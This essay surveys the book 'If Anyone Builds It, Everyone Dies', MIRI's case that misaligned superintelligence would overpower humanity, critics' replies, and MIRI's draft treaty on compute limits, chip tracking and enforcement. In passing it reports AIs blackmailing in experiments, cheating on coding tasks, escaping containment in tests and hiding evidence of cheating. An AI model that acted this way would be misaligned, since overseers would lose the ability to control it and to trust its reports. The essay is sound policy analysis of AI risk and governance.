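In mid-September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote it for people who had never followed the debate about AI, and argued for the kind of worldwide halt Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME two years earlier.

The book's title shortens a more careful claim, which Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare. The full claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to build a safe superintelligence, though they do not think it is impossible in principle.

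### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the view that superintelligence is physically possible, and that companies with strong reasons to build it will eventually succeed unless someone stops them. Their case then runs, in outline:

1. Developers grow AIs and do not design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can read the numbers and tell what the system will do. The authors compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't predict its behaviour from its DNA.
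2. Training does not fix what an AI will want. Evolution favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, and one result was people who crave ice cream. In the same way, training an AI to be helpful can leave it with strange drives that only looked like helpfulness during training. "Wanting" here needs no feelings. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it keeps finding ways to.
3. A superintelligence with alien aims would win a conflict with humanity. It could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has discovered yet. It would not have to hate anyone. People could build a rival to it, and they are made of, and live on, resources it could use for something else.
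4. There is no second try. Developers can safely test only AIs that are too weak to kill everyone. The first AI that is strong enough has to be safe already, much as a space probe has to work after launch, when engineers can no longer reach it.

In February, MIRI had published a shorter statement of its position, *The Problem*, on its website. Bensinger mainly wrote it, and it is independent of the book but reaches the same conclusion. He describes a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists working at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

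MIRI also explains there why it does not simply propose spending more on alignment. Whoever ran a crash programme would have to identify the few experts able to recognise a fatal proposal, among many people with reasons to oversell their own. Those experts would then need the authority to reject any bad proposal, even if that meant rejecting all of them at first. MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers, and it wants the halt to last at least until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity.

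### Why it does not matter who builds it

The authors think developers' good intentions won't help, because no developer knows how to make an AI carry them out. MIRI compares superintelligence to a suicide bomb that kills its maker along with everyone else, whether the maker is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship.

Yudkowsky told The New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. But he said this made no difference and the law should treat them all the same, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. Albergotti (2025) reported in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that Yudkowsky and Soares would also close Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever founded.

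If, to use invented numbers, a careful developer had a 40% chance of building a safe superintelligence and a reckless one had 5%, it would matter a lot which finished first. Anyone who thought a halt was impossible could then reasonably help the careful one win. If their chances were 2% and 1%, helping the careful one would hardly be worth the trouble.

The case for a halt needs less certainty than the title expresses. It does not strictly need the claim that developers grow their AIs, which is mainly evidence that they can't choose an AI's aims. The other three claims are essential. A reader who gave each of them a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of extinction at

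0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.

At 95% each, the result is 86%. The lower figure is far from the certainty of "everyone dies", but most people would give up a great deal to avoid a one-in-three chance of it. To support a halt, they would also need to believe that governments can impose one and that no less drastic measure would work nearly as well, and those beliefs are about politics as much as AI.

### What the authors ask for

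Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree by treaty to put the most powerful AI chips under international monitoring and to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without such monitoring. They say governments not yet convinced should at least build an off switch, which they consider a useful first step but not enough.

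The philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised the book, had an AI model summarise it to avoid introducing his own bias. He posted the summary in a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary, the book also calls on journalists and ordinary citizens to press their leaders to act.

One objection to a ban is that some countries would refuse it. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no government would refuse if it understood the threat. Their example is North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. They think people who expect a country to cheat are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they agree that such a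 leader might take the gamble.

That imaginary leader is not very eccentric. In a survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts from late 2023, which Albergotti cites, the median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction was also 5%. Suppose a leader thinks that killing everyone would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. If everyone else keeps the treaty, the leader gains by cheating when

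1 − d > 10 × d,

where d is the leader's estimate of the chance that the AI kills everyone. That is true whenever d is below about 9%. A leader who accepted the median expert's view would cheat.

The limit is much higher if the leader expects other countries to cheat too, because complying with the treaty would then save no one. A leader who put the danger at 40% would want nobody to build a superintelligence, but might race anyway out of distrust. Only a leader who is nearly certain of disaster would see nothing to gain by racing. A reader can therefore want a halt without sharing the authors' certainty, but the authors' confidence that countries would comply depends on leaders coming to share it.

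The authors rely on the countries that are convinced to deter any leaders who never are. A coalition including the United States, China and Russia would make clear that it regards any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives, and would use force as a last resort. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, posted in April 2026, Yudkowsky applied his 2023 airstrike proposal to North Korea, which has about fifty nuclear bombs, and wrote that he did not expect it to answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons.

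### Sales and reviews

The book sold well at first, reaching eighth place in nonfiction on Apple Books and second in Britain, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes praise from a reader who wanted to bring it to every political and corporate leader in the world.

Press critics were less favourable. Stephen Marche of The New York Times compared reading the book to being with "the most annoying students you met in college" while they try mushrooms. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) faulted both the technical analysis and the geopolitics. Many people who already worried about AI recommended the book to outsiders but rejected some of it. Mowshowitz, in a favourable *Book Review*, agreed with the title provided that "probably" was added before "dies".

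### Objections to the danger

Clara Collier takes the risk of superintelligence seriously but thought the book made the case for it badly. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, she wrote that the book's claim that humanity gets no second try depends on AI leaping suddenly from weak to overwhelming. She complained that the book introduces this leap in two sentences and gives no reason to expect it. If progress is continuous, she argued, people can learn from the failures of AIs only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. She also thought the book used evidence selectively, because it cites Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that became jealous and hostile in 2023, without mentioning that developers have since made such behaviour very rare.

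Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED is the book's initials). He said the authors had deliberately written their extinction story around an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has beaten humanity, to show that their argument did not need a sudden leap in AI capability. He compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed. Earlier space missions would provide useful experience, but there would still be only one attempt to deflect it.

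Harms is right that slow progress does not provide a second attempt. But the chance of succeeding on the first attempt depends on how much people have learned from weaker AIs, and Harms agreed that a long period of practice would help. The remaining disagreement is about how much it would help, and analogies to an asteroid or a space probe cannot settle that.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) raised the more basic objection that nobody can test the book's theory, because it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. Matthew Barnett had opposed an indefinite pause in the 2023 debate, and the three had since founded an AI company, Mechanize. When today's AIs behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the AIs to produce it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied that a coworker's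 homemade cookies might be poisoned too, but nobody assumes so without a reason.

They also doubted that there is a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs that can kill everyone. They expected AIs to spend time in between, when they would be like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world, and people could notice problems and fix them.

*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's answer that an AI people can safely test does not see a realistic chance to kill everyone, whereas the AI that matters does. This is a good reason not to be reassured by polite chatbots. But Yudkowsky and Soares still need to make predictions, because they count bad behaviour in current AIs, such as blackmail in experiments and cheating on programming tasks, as support for their theory. A lasting decline in such behaviour should therefore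 count against it. By April 2026 Yudkowsky could also cite AIs that had broken out of containment during tests, or had cheated and then cleaned up the evidence.

Kraus thought the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. The book's fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved in 2025, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful regulation. Kraus found this unrealistic, and expected visible harm from earlier AIs to frighten governments into acting. He doubted the authors' certainty, but he did not rule out a treaty, and he wrote that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

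### Many small measures or one large one

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had once worked with both authors, recommended the book to general readers but suggested that they skip the last part, which contains the proposals. He thought it plausible that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence in a world like today's. But he also thought researchers might have years of experience with powerful AIs that misbehave before superintelligence is possible, and he wanted to focus on using those years well.

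MacAskill called his approach "everything and the kitchen sink". He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and thought that many technical and political measures would each reduce it a little. He worried that people who accepted the book's message would neglect the easier measures, or would decide that a decades-long ban would never happen and give up. He had once tried to interest a very rich donor in AI safety. The donor took the danger seriously but assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which he thought was a stupid idea and was annoyed to hear. MacAskill suspected that the TIME article was partly responsible for this assumption.

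This looks like a disagreement about strategy, but much of it comes from different estimates of the danger. Suppose the risk is 30% and each of five measures removes a fifth of whatever risk remains. Together they reduce it to

0.3 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 10%.

Now suppose the risk is 95%, and each measure removes only a fiftieth of it because nobody understands the underlying problem. Then the risk falls only to

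0.95 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 86%.

It would be foolish to neglect small measures if each one lowered the risk a little, but they hardly matter if they only delay extinction. Yudkowsky plainly believes something like the latter. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he wrote that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, and that everyone would just die slightly later.

The two sides agreed about the off switch. MacAskill thought the ability to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable, and said he did not oppose government monitoring of computing power. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supported building an off switch first but partly disagreed with a long halt. Bensinger told Shlegeris that this agreement mattered far more to MIRI than the exact level of risk. Shlegeris answered that the authors had still chosen to center their book on the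 claim that he and MacAskill rejected.

### What a halt would cost

Collier wrote that mainstream AI safety organisations think the limit of eight GPUs would be impossible to implement, and would ruin the world economy if anyone managed it. Companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of such chips. Harms asked how the limit would ruin anything, since eight top chips cost more than $200,000 and very few people own that many. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing tools such as ChatGPT, and governments could make exceptions for medical AI, so the world would lose only the extra growth that better AI might bring.

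This answer works better for households than for investors. In April 2026 Yudkowsky put the value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, at $4.5 trillion, and much of that depends on future sales that a halt would prevent. Investors' losses would be worth bearing to avoid extinction, but they would give powerful people a strong reason to fight the treaty.

Like the cap Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, the limit would weaken as algorithms improved. Twenty thousand chips is 2,500 times as many as eight. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, eight chips could do the work of the 20,000 in about seven years. With the 60-fold yearly improvement that MIRI's governance team thought possible, it would take less than two years. A higher limit would be easier to accept but would stop working sooner.

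### Can a treaty do it?

An anonymous reviewer with a background in social science and national security read the book partly to see what it said about international cooperation. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* compared using a treaty against the danger the book describes to answering a drug cartel war on one's street with a stern resolution from the homeowners' association. The reviewer still accepted at least a 10% chance of something terrible happening to most of humanity, and would have pressed a pause button at once if one existed and had no side effects.

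The reviewer gave two precedents. Under the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, dozens of countries renounced war, and the Second World War began eleven years later. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons once an international authority controlled all nuclear projects, and the Soviet Union refused. The pact is weak evidence because it had no inspectors and no penalties. The Baruch Plan included both, and it failed even though only one country had the bomb and no company stood to make a fortune from it.

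The reviewer could not offer a better remedy when asked for one, but suggested that a world government might be able to ban AI, or that governments could force everyone who knows how to build it into a kind of monastery without computers and hunt down those who refused. The reviewer did not expect either to work, but thought they at least matched the size of the threat. A reader replied that the book's proposal required much less than a world government, and that it might be enough for the United States, China and perhaps Russia to agree to bomb any data centre they could not monitor. The same reader thought the failure of the Baruch Plan meant that humanity would probably fail this time too, but that it should still try.

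Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of nuclear weapons after 1946. In eighty years only about ten countries have built them, and nobody has fought a large nuclear war. They write that another eighty years before superintelligence might well be enough. They also cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement.

But that success came from an easier kind of agreement. The nuclear treaty of 1968 let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, so they had to give up very little. Under a halt, the countries that lead in AI would have to give up the most. A halt would also have to hold the number of superintelligences at zero, which makes cheating more rewarding. A country that secretly builds 800 warheads hardly changes the balance if it and its rival have agreed to keep 1,000 each, but it can dictate terms if they have agreed to have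 none.

The potential profit from AI makes this harder still. Unlike nuclear weapons, which earn their owners nothing, a controllable AGI might make the company that built it the richest in history. Defenders of a treaty reply that a country could not openly run its economy on an illegal AI, and that even a government tempted to cheat would want the others watched. This weakens the commercial motive to cheat, but a secret AI could still give its owner a decisive military advantage over other countries.

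Some critics argued that a treaty only some countries kept might be worse than none, because it would stop the most careful developers and leave AI development to governments that cheated. Barnett and Scher had cited the ban on biological weapons as a precedent for a halt, but the Soviet Union signed that ban and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff until the early 1990s. If MIRI is right about the danger, though, careful developers would kill everyone too, so stopping them would not make the outcome worse.

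Even treaties that eventually fail can delay what they prohibit. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb 21 years after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 21-year delay would be a remarkable achievement for an agreement on AI, but MIRI thinks alignment may take several generations.

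## The draft treaty of 2025: limits, inspection and enforcement

Members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI what legislation would help, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a page on the book's website. MIRI's Technical Governance Team responded with a draft treaty for a world whose leaders are already alarmed about superintelligence. MIRI called it a starting point and warned that policy experts had not written it and that it might contain foolish mistakes.

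In November 2025 the team published a revised version in a longer report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The report sets out fifteen articles, with the reasons and historical precedents for each. Countries that join would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. Since nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, they would also agree to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable. People could keep using existing AIs.

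The agreement covers both hardware and algorithms, as Yudkowsky's 2022 argument requires. Governments would limit the size of training runs, guard the chips so that nobody could exceed the limit unnoticed, and forbid research that would make it useless.

### Two countries in charge

The United States and China would start the agreement, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The team expects most other governments to follow two countries with so much influence, though some might need pressure. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation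 Treaty.

The two founders form an Executive Council, which can add members and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council keeps the registers, coordinates inspections and updates the technical rules. In an emergency, its director can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The version on the book's website, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is less centred on the United States and China. A new international agency does the inspecting, supervised by a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The council decides most things by majority vote. The November version leaves most of the checking to the United States and China, which have large intelligence services and would want to rely on their own findings anyway.

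The website draft lets a majority of the council's fifteen members order a "challenge inspection", a visit at short notice to a site that some member finds suspicious. The November version requires the council to agree unanimously, and at first the council is only the United States and China. Washington and Beijing would probably find this version easier to accept, but it gives each of them a veto over inspections of its own territory. If American officials suspected a secret data centre in China, they could not send inspectors there without China's consent, and would have to rely on their own spies and then on threats. The team modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

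### What people could train

The limits depend on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train an AI.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nobody needs permission |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers need approval, and inspectors can monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the Technical Body grants an exemption |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an AI that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

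In the middle band, a developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors access to the data, and estimate the size of the run in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing and check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the AI during training and can stop the run if the AI shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt particular kinds of work, such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

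The website draft has the same numbers but is more lenient in the middle band. It has no list of approved methods, and it lets the developer go ahead if the agency does not answer within thirty days, whereas under the November version no answer counts as a refusal.

Developers had already trained models with more computing than the ban would allow. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. According to MIRI, about 30 of them had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave room for error and for better training methods.

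The rule for older AIs closes a loophole. Governments can't recall a model once anyone can download it, but they can stop people from building a much stronger one from it.

The limits have to fall as methods improve, but the veto can also prevent this. The director can lower a limit for thirty days, after which either founding country can block the reduction. If the two countries disagree, the old limit stays in force and becomes laxer in effect every year.

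### Finding and guarding the chips

The agreement regulates chips, which are expensive physical objects, because nobody can see a training run from outside. It measures computing power in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can visit. Chips count as one group if they share a building, are linked by fast connections, or work on the same job. Companies would still own their chips and could keep using them, remotely if necessary.

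The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s was twice the limit in the book. MIRI later compared that many chips to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the limit would affect some academics but not people with gaming computers.

In an online discussion of the report, one reader called the limit of 16 H100s too strict and suggested allowing 64. The reader argued that the largest training runs of the time had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and that 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to do that much computing. A co-author replied that the disagreement came mostly from the training limit, since the team wanted to make it impractical to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP in secret, which is 500 times less.

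Governments would have 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the limit. The team expects them to locate sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth and more than 100 by the hundredth, and then to spend up to two years tracking down the rest. Many countries would therefore miss the deadline even if everything went as planned. But most of the world's AI chips are in a few very large sites, so governments would secure most of the computing power quickly.

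New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher (2025) guessed in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that about three factories in the world produce the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The November version also lets the council limit yearly production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

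Old chips are harder to track because some have already disappeared from official records. Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Elliot Stewart (October 2026) reported trade data in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, suggesting smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price, that would buy about 96,000 H100s.

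### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors also need to know whether a registered data centre is running an existing AI, which is allowed, or training a new one. They could install cameras, measure the electricity, heat and network traffic, and require the owner to declare every job. They could then repeat a small sample of the declared jobs on other chips to see whether the results match.

A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a typical large training run, each group works on different data, and all the groups exchange corrections to the model before every new step, so slow connections make the run very inefficient. Chips that only answer users' questions hardly need to communicate with other groups. Scher called this early-stage research and acknowledged that it might fail if developers got better at training across slow connections.

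Eventually the chips might automatically report their own activity. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that can do this securely even when a hostile government owns them. Until then, the team wants inspectors on site. If the inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, its owner has to switch the chips off.

### A run just over the limit

Suppose a company secretly trains an AI with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% more than the agreement allows. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that suits AI training, and the team assumes that developers achieve half of that in practice. Each chip then does about 8.55 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs

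1.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8.55 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 12,900 chip-days.

| H100s | Length of the run | Cost of the chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.2 years | $0.5 million |
| 100 | 129 days | $3.1 million |
| 1,000 | 13 days | $31 million |
| 10,000 | 31 hours | $310 million |

If the company uses 1,000 chips, they need about 700 kilowatts, as much as several hundred homes. That is too little to stand out on a satellite image or in records of electricity use. Investigators would learn more from sales records, which show who bought the chips, and from interviewing the technicians who installed the cooling. An employee might also report the site. The agreement protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them and their families asylum.

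If the chips were in a registered data centre, inspectors would have a much better chance of catching the company. It would have to get around the slow connections and explain two weeks of heavy computing that did not match its declared jobs.

Speed is a problem in either case. When one country accuses another of a violation, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the council then orders an inspection, the government has another 24 hours to open the site. Even if the council decides instantly, this can take six days, and by then the run on 1,000 chips would be almost half finished. With 10,000 chips, the same run would finish before the government had to acknowledge the complaint. Investigators therefore have to find the chips before the company uses them.

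One such run would probably not be a disaster, because many existing AIs were trained with more computing power. A run 100 times the limit would be more worrying, but it would need 10,000 H100s for about four months, and intelligence services can probably find a site of that size. The low limit gives them time to catch a violator before it develops anything new.

The company could also split its 1,000 chips among 63 sites, with no more than 16 at each. This would still be illegal because the chips would be working on the same job, but nobody has to register a group that small. Training across so many sites is currently slow and awkward, and the team wants to ban research that would make it easier.

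### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues wrote that banning research is normally a bad idea and that they were not excited about it. They thought it necessary because better algorithms would eventually make home computers dangerous, and they did not want governments to monitor those. They estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for AI by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, cut the necessary computing by a factor of seven. A different kind of AI might need very few chips.

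The ban would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across many small sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. Some of this work would be illegal, and researchers could do the rest only under supervision. They could still develop AI for particular uses, such as finding drugs or designing materials. The stricter website draft restricted all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning.

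A method invented for reading X-rays may also improve a chatbot, and the Technical Body would have to decide such difficult cases. When a reader summed up this part of the agreement as creating a committee to decide what counts as AGI research and ban it, a member of the team conceded that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

To check that countries obey the research ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some companies. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A small group looking for a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be very hard to detect. In August, Scher had called verification of the ban one of the plan's "big question marks".

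In the United States, the ban might also be unconstitutional. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. Officials used the law in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this violated free speech.

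Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse its power to watch researchers and control computing. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might put one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made.

### Rewards, sanctions and force

Members may own large numbers of AI chips and buy new ones, as long as inspectors can monitor them. Countries outside the treaty may not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. In a later post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI added that members could share their computing clusters for beneficial uses, that rich members could help poor ones pay for inspections, and that members could refuse to import AI services from non-members. MIRI expects the chips non-members already own to wear out and become obsolete, which should favor the coalition over time.

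Researchers might move to a country outside the agreement, and a few experts could greatly help a weak programme. MIRI wants member countries to offer researchers safer jobs and to make clear that anyone who does banned research abroad risks arrest.

If a country appears to be working toward superintelligence, members are supposed to start with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a member may sabotage the project by hacking it, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Members may take these "protective actions" against both members and non-members, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME. The country that attacks has to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it end the attack. It may not take territory or try to overthrow the government, and other members promise not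 to retaliate.

Like Yudkowsky, the team wanted countries to know about this in advance. The text also limits when and how members may attack, but the limits are weak. Any member can act alone if it has "credible evidence", and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's agreement. A country outside the coalition has made no promise not to retaliate.

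A member can leave after twelve months' notice, but it first has to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. That requirement might work for a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply if either decided to leave. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each of the two countries permanently disable the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

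### Treaties it resembles

The team cites at least one precedent for every article as evidence that governments can agree to such measures. It does not claim that the precedents prove the measures would work.

The basic bargain comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get the peaceful uses of a technology if they accept inspections. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras. But a reactor is different from a bomb, while Scher pointed out that a more useful AI is also a more dangerous one. A halt also could not tolerate even one failure like North Korea's development of nuclear weapons.

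American and Soviet arms control shows that enemies can inspect each other. For thirteen years, each country could post inspectors at the gates of a factory that had made the other's missiles, and a 1991 treaty required them to share data from missile tests. Governments owned those weapons, however, while private companies own most AI. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also allow better AI every year, whereas the limit of 150 kilotons that the two countries set on underground tests in 1974 still allows bombs no stronger than it did then.

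The draft treaty models its surprise inspections and dispute settlement on the chemical weapons treaty. Members of the chemical weapons treaty declared 97 factories and have destroyed most of them. But nearly everyone already regarded chemical weapons as dangerous, and few governments thought they were giving up much. In that treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for a surprise inspection, known as a "challenge inspection", so there is little evidence about how well one would work against a powerful country.

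Scher used the ban on biological weapons to show that governments already forbid some research. But the ban has no inspectors to catch violations, and the Soviet Union broke it by running a secret weapons programme.

He also mentioned the ozone agreement, but cautioned that the market for the chemicals it phased out was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. Comparing a market with the value of a company does not show exactly how much harder an agreement on AI would be, but it leaves little doubt that many more people would lose money.

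For the use of force, the team relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and on precedents such as the June 2025 strikes on Iran. But the Charter refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and members of a defensive alliance such as NATO also promise to respond to one, whereas a coalition that bombed a data centre would be striking first. The closest thing to an alliance among the team's examples is the Cold War system through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Communist bloc. Those countries were friends with a common enemy, while under this agreement the two main rivals would have to run the controls together.

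Scher argued that AI is easier in one way, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. The same argument appears in the book, but this danger deters only governments that believe in it.

### Would it have worked in 2025?

Scher and colleagues believed that their proposal would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if the United States, China and most other countries implemented it at once and in earnest. They said that the political will to do so did not exist.

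The case that the treaty could be enforced against companies and small countries is fairly convincing. In 2025 nobody could train a leading AI without thousands of chips, and a handful of firms controlled the supply. A company would find it hard to hide a large data centre from its own government. A small country would have to obtain the chips, recruit the experts and withstand pressure from both superpowers.

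The claim is much weaker for a secret project run by one of the superpowers. Suppose China kept 100,000 smuggled H100s, the low end of the team's estimate, out of the register. Those chips could do 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as the largest training run of the time, in about 58 days. A single site that large would be easy to find, but China could split the chips among a hundred sites of 1,000 each, and the team was unsure whether intelligence services could detect sites that small. China would then have to train one AI across all of them, which is difficult, and keep thousands of people quiet. The United States could hide chips too. In August, Scher had worried that both governments might "siphon a bit off to the side", each with some of its best scientists.

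Such a project would still have had to get from the AIs of 2025 to superintelligence without the money, open discussion and ever-growing data centres that had driven progress until then. The agreement would probably have slowed even a superpower a great deal. It is unclear whether it could have held for decades, because nobody had tested the verification methods it would have depended on.

The claim also depended on timing. The team thought governments could safely let people run the AIs of August 2025 because they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Once an AI can do AI research, tracking a few thousand human experts is no longer enough, and inspectors have to know what everyone is using the AI for. Delay also makes inspection harder because powerful AIs spread. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best free models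 that run on a single consumer chip were a year or less behind the leading AIs. If developers trained a dangerous AI before the agreement began, people might soon be able to run something similar at home, and the limits on training and large clusters would not cover it.

When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the report in conference proceedings the following July, they still claimed in the summary that the plan would be sufficient "if implemented today", although their assessment of what AIs could do was from the previous August.

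### Falling prices and the training limit

In September 2026, Epoch AI published *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which reported that the cost of getting a given score on a test of AI ability was falling 13-fold a year. That decline seems to threaten any fixed limit on computing. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, with data since 2023.

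In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for about 0.04 cents. The cost fell about 725-fold, far more than the 47-fold that the average rate would give over 18 months. Other estimates vary widely too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

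Epoch's 13-fold annual fall is in the price of using an AI that is already trained, whereas the agreement limits the operations that go into training. Tabarrok (2026) writes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that a given level of intelligence needs much less spending on inference, which means running the AI. If the computing needed for training also fell 13-fold a year, a developer who stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP could match the largest run of 2025 in about two and a half years. At the 3-fold rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would take between five and six years.

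The price of an answer can fall even as the computing used in training rises. A developer can use more computing to train a small AI for much longer than usual, so that it does as well as a large one and costs far less to run. Cheaper chips also lower the price of an answer without changing the number of operations. The 13-fold figure therefore does not show that the training limit would have to fall 13-fold a year.

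More efficient software does matter for what the agreement doesn't restrict. Anyone could keep 16 H100s without registering them and run existing AIs on them. If better software alone made running an AI 13 times cheaper, the same chips could do 13 times as much work. That is harmless as long as the AIs themselves are harmless, but it would matter a great deal if they could do research on better AIs.

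A real halt would slow this trend, though it is unclear by how much, since it would stop most work on better chips and new models. The website draft explicitly restricted research on making AI cheaper to use. The corresponding article in the November version mentions only training methods, although the team wrote in its notes that the ban should include improvements in how AIs run.

### "Plan A"

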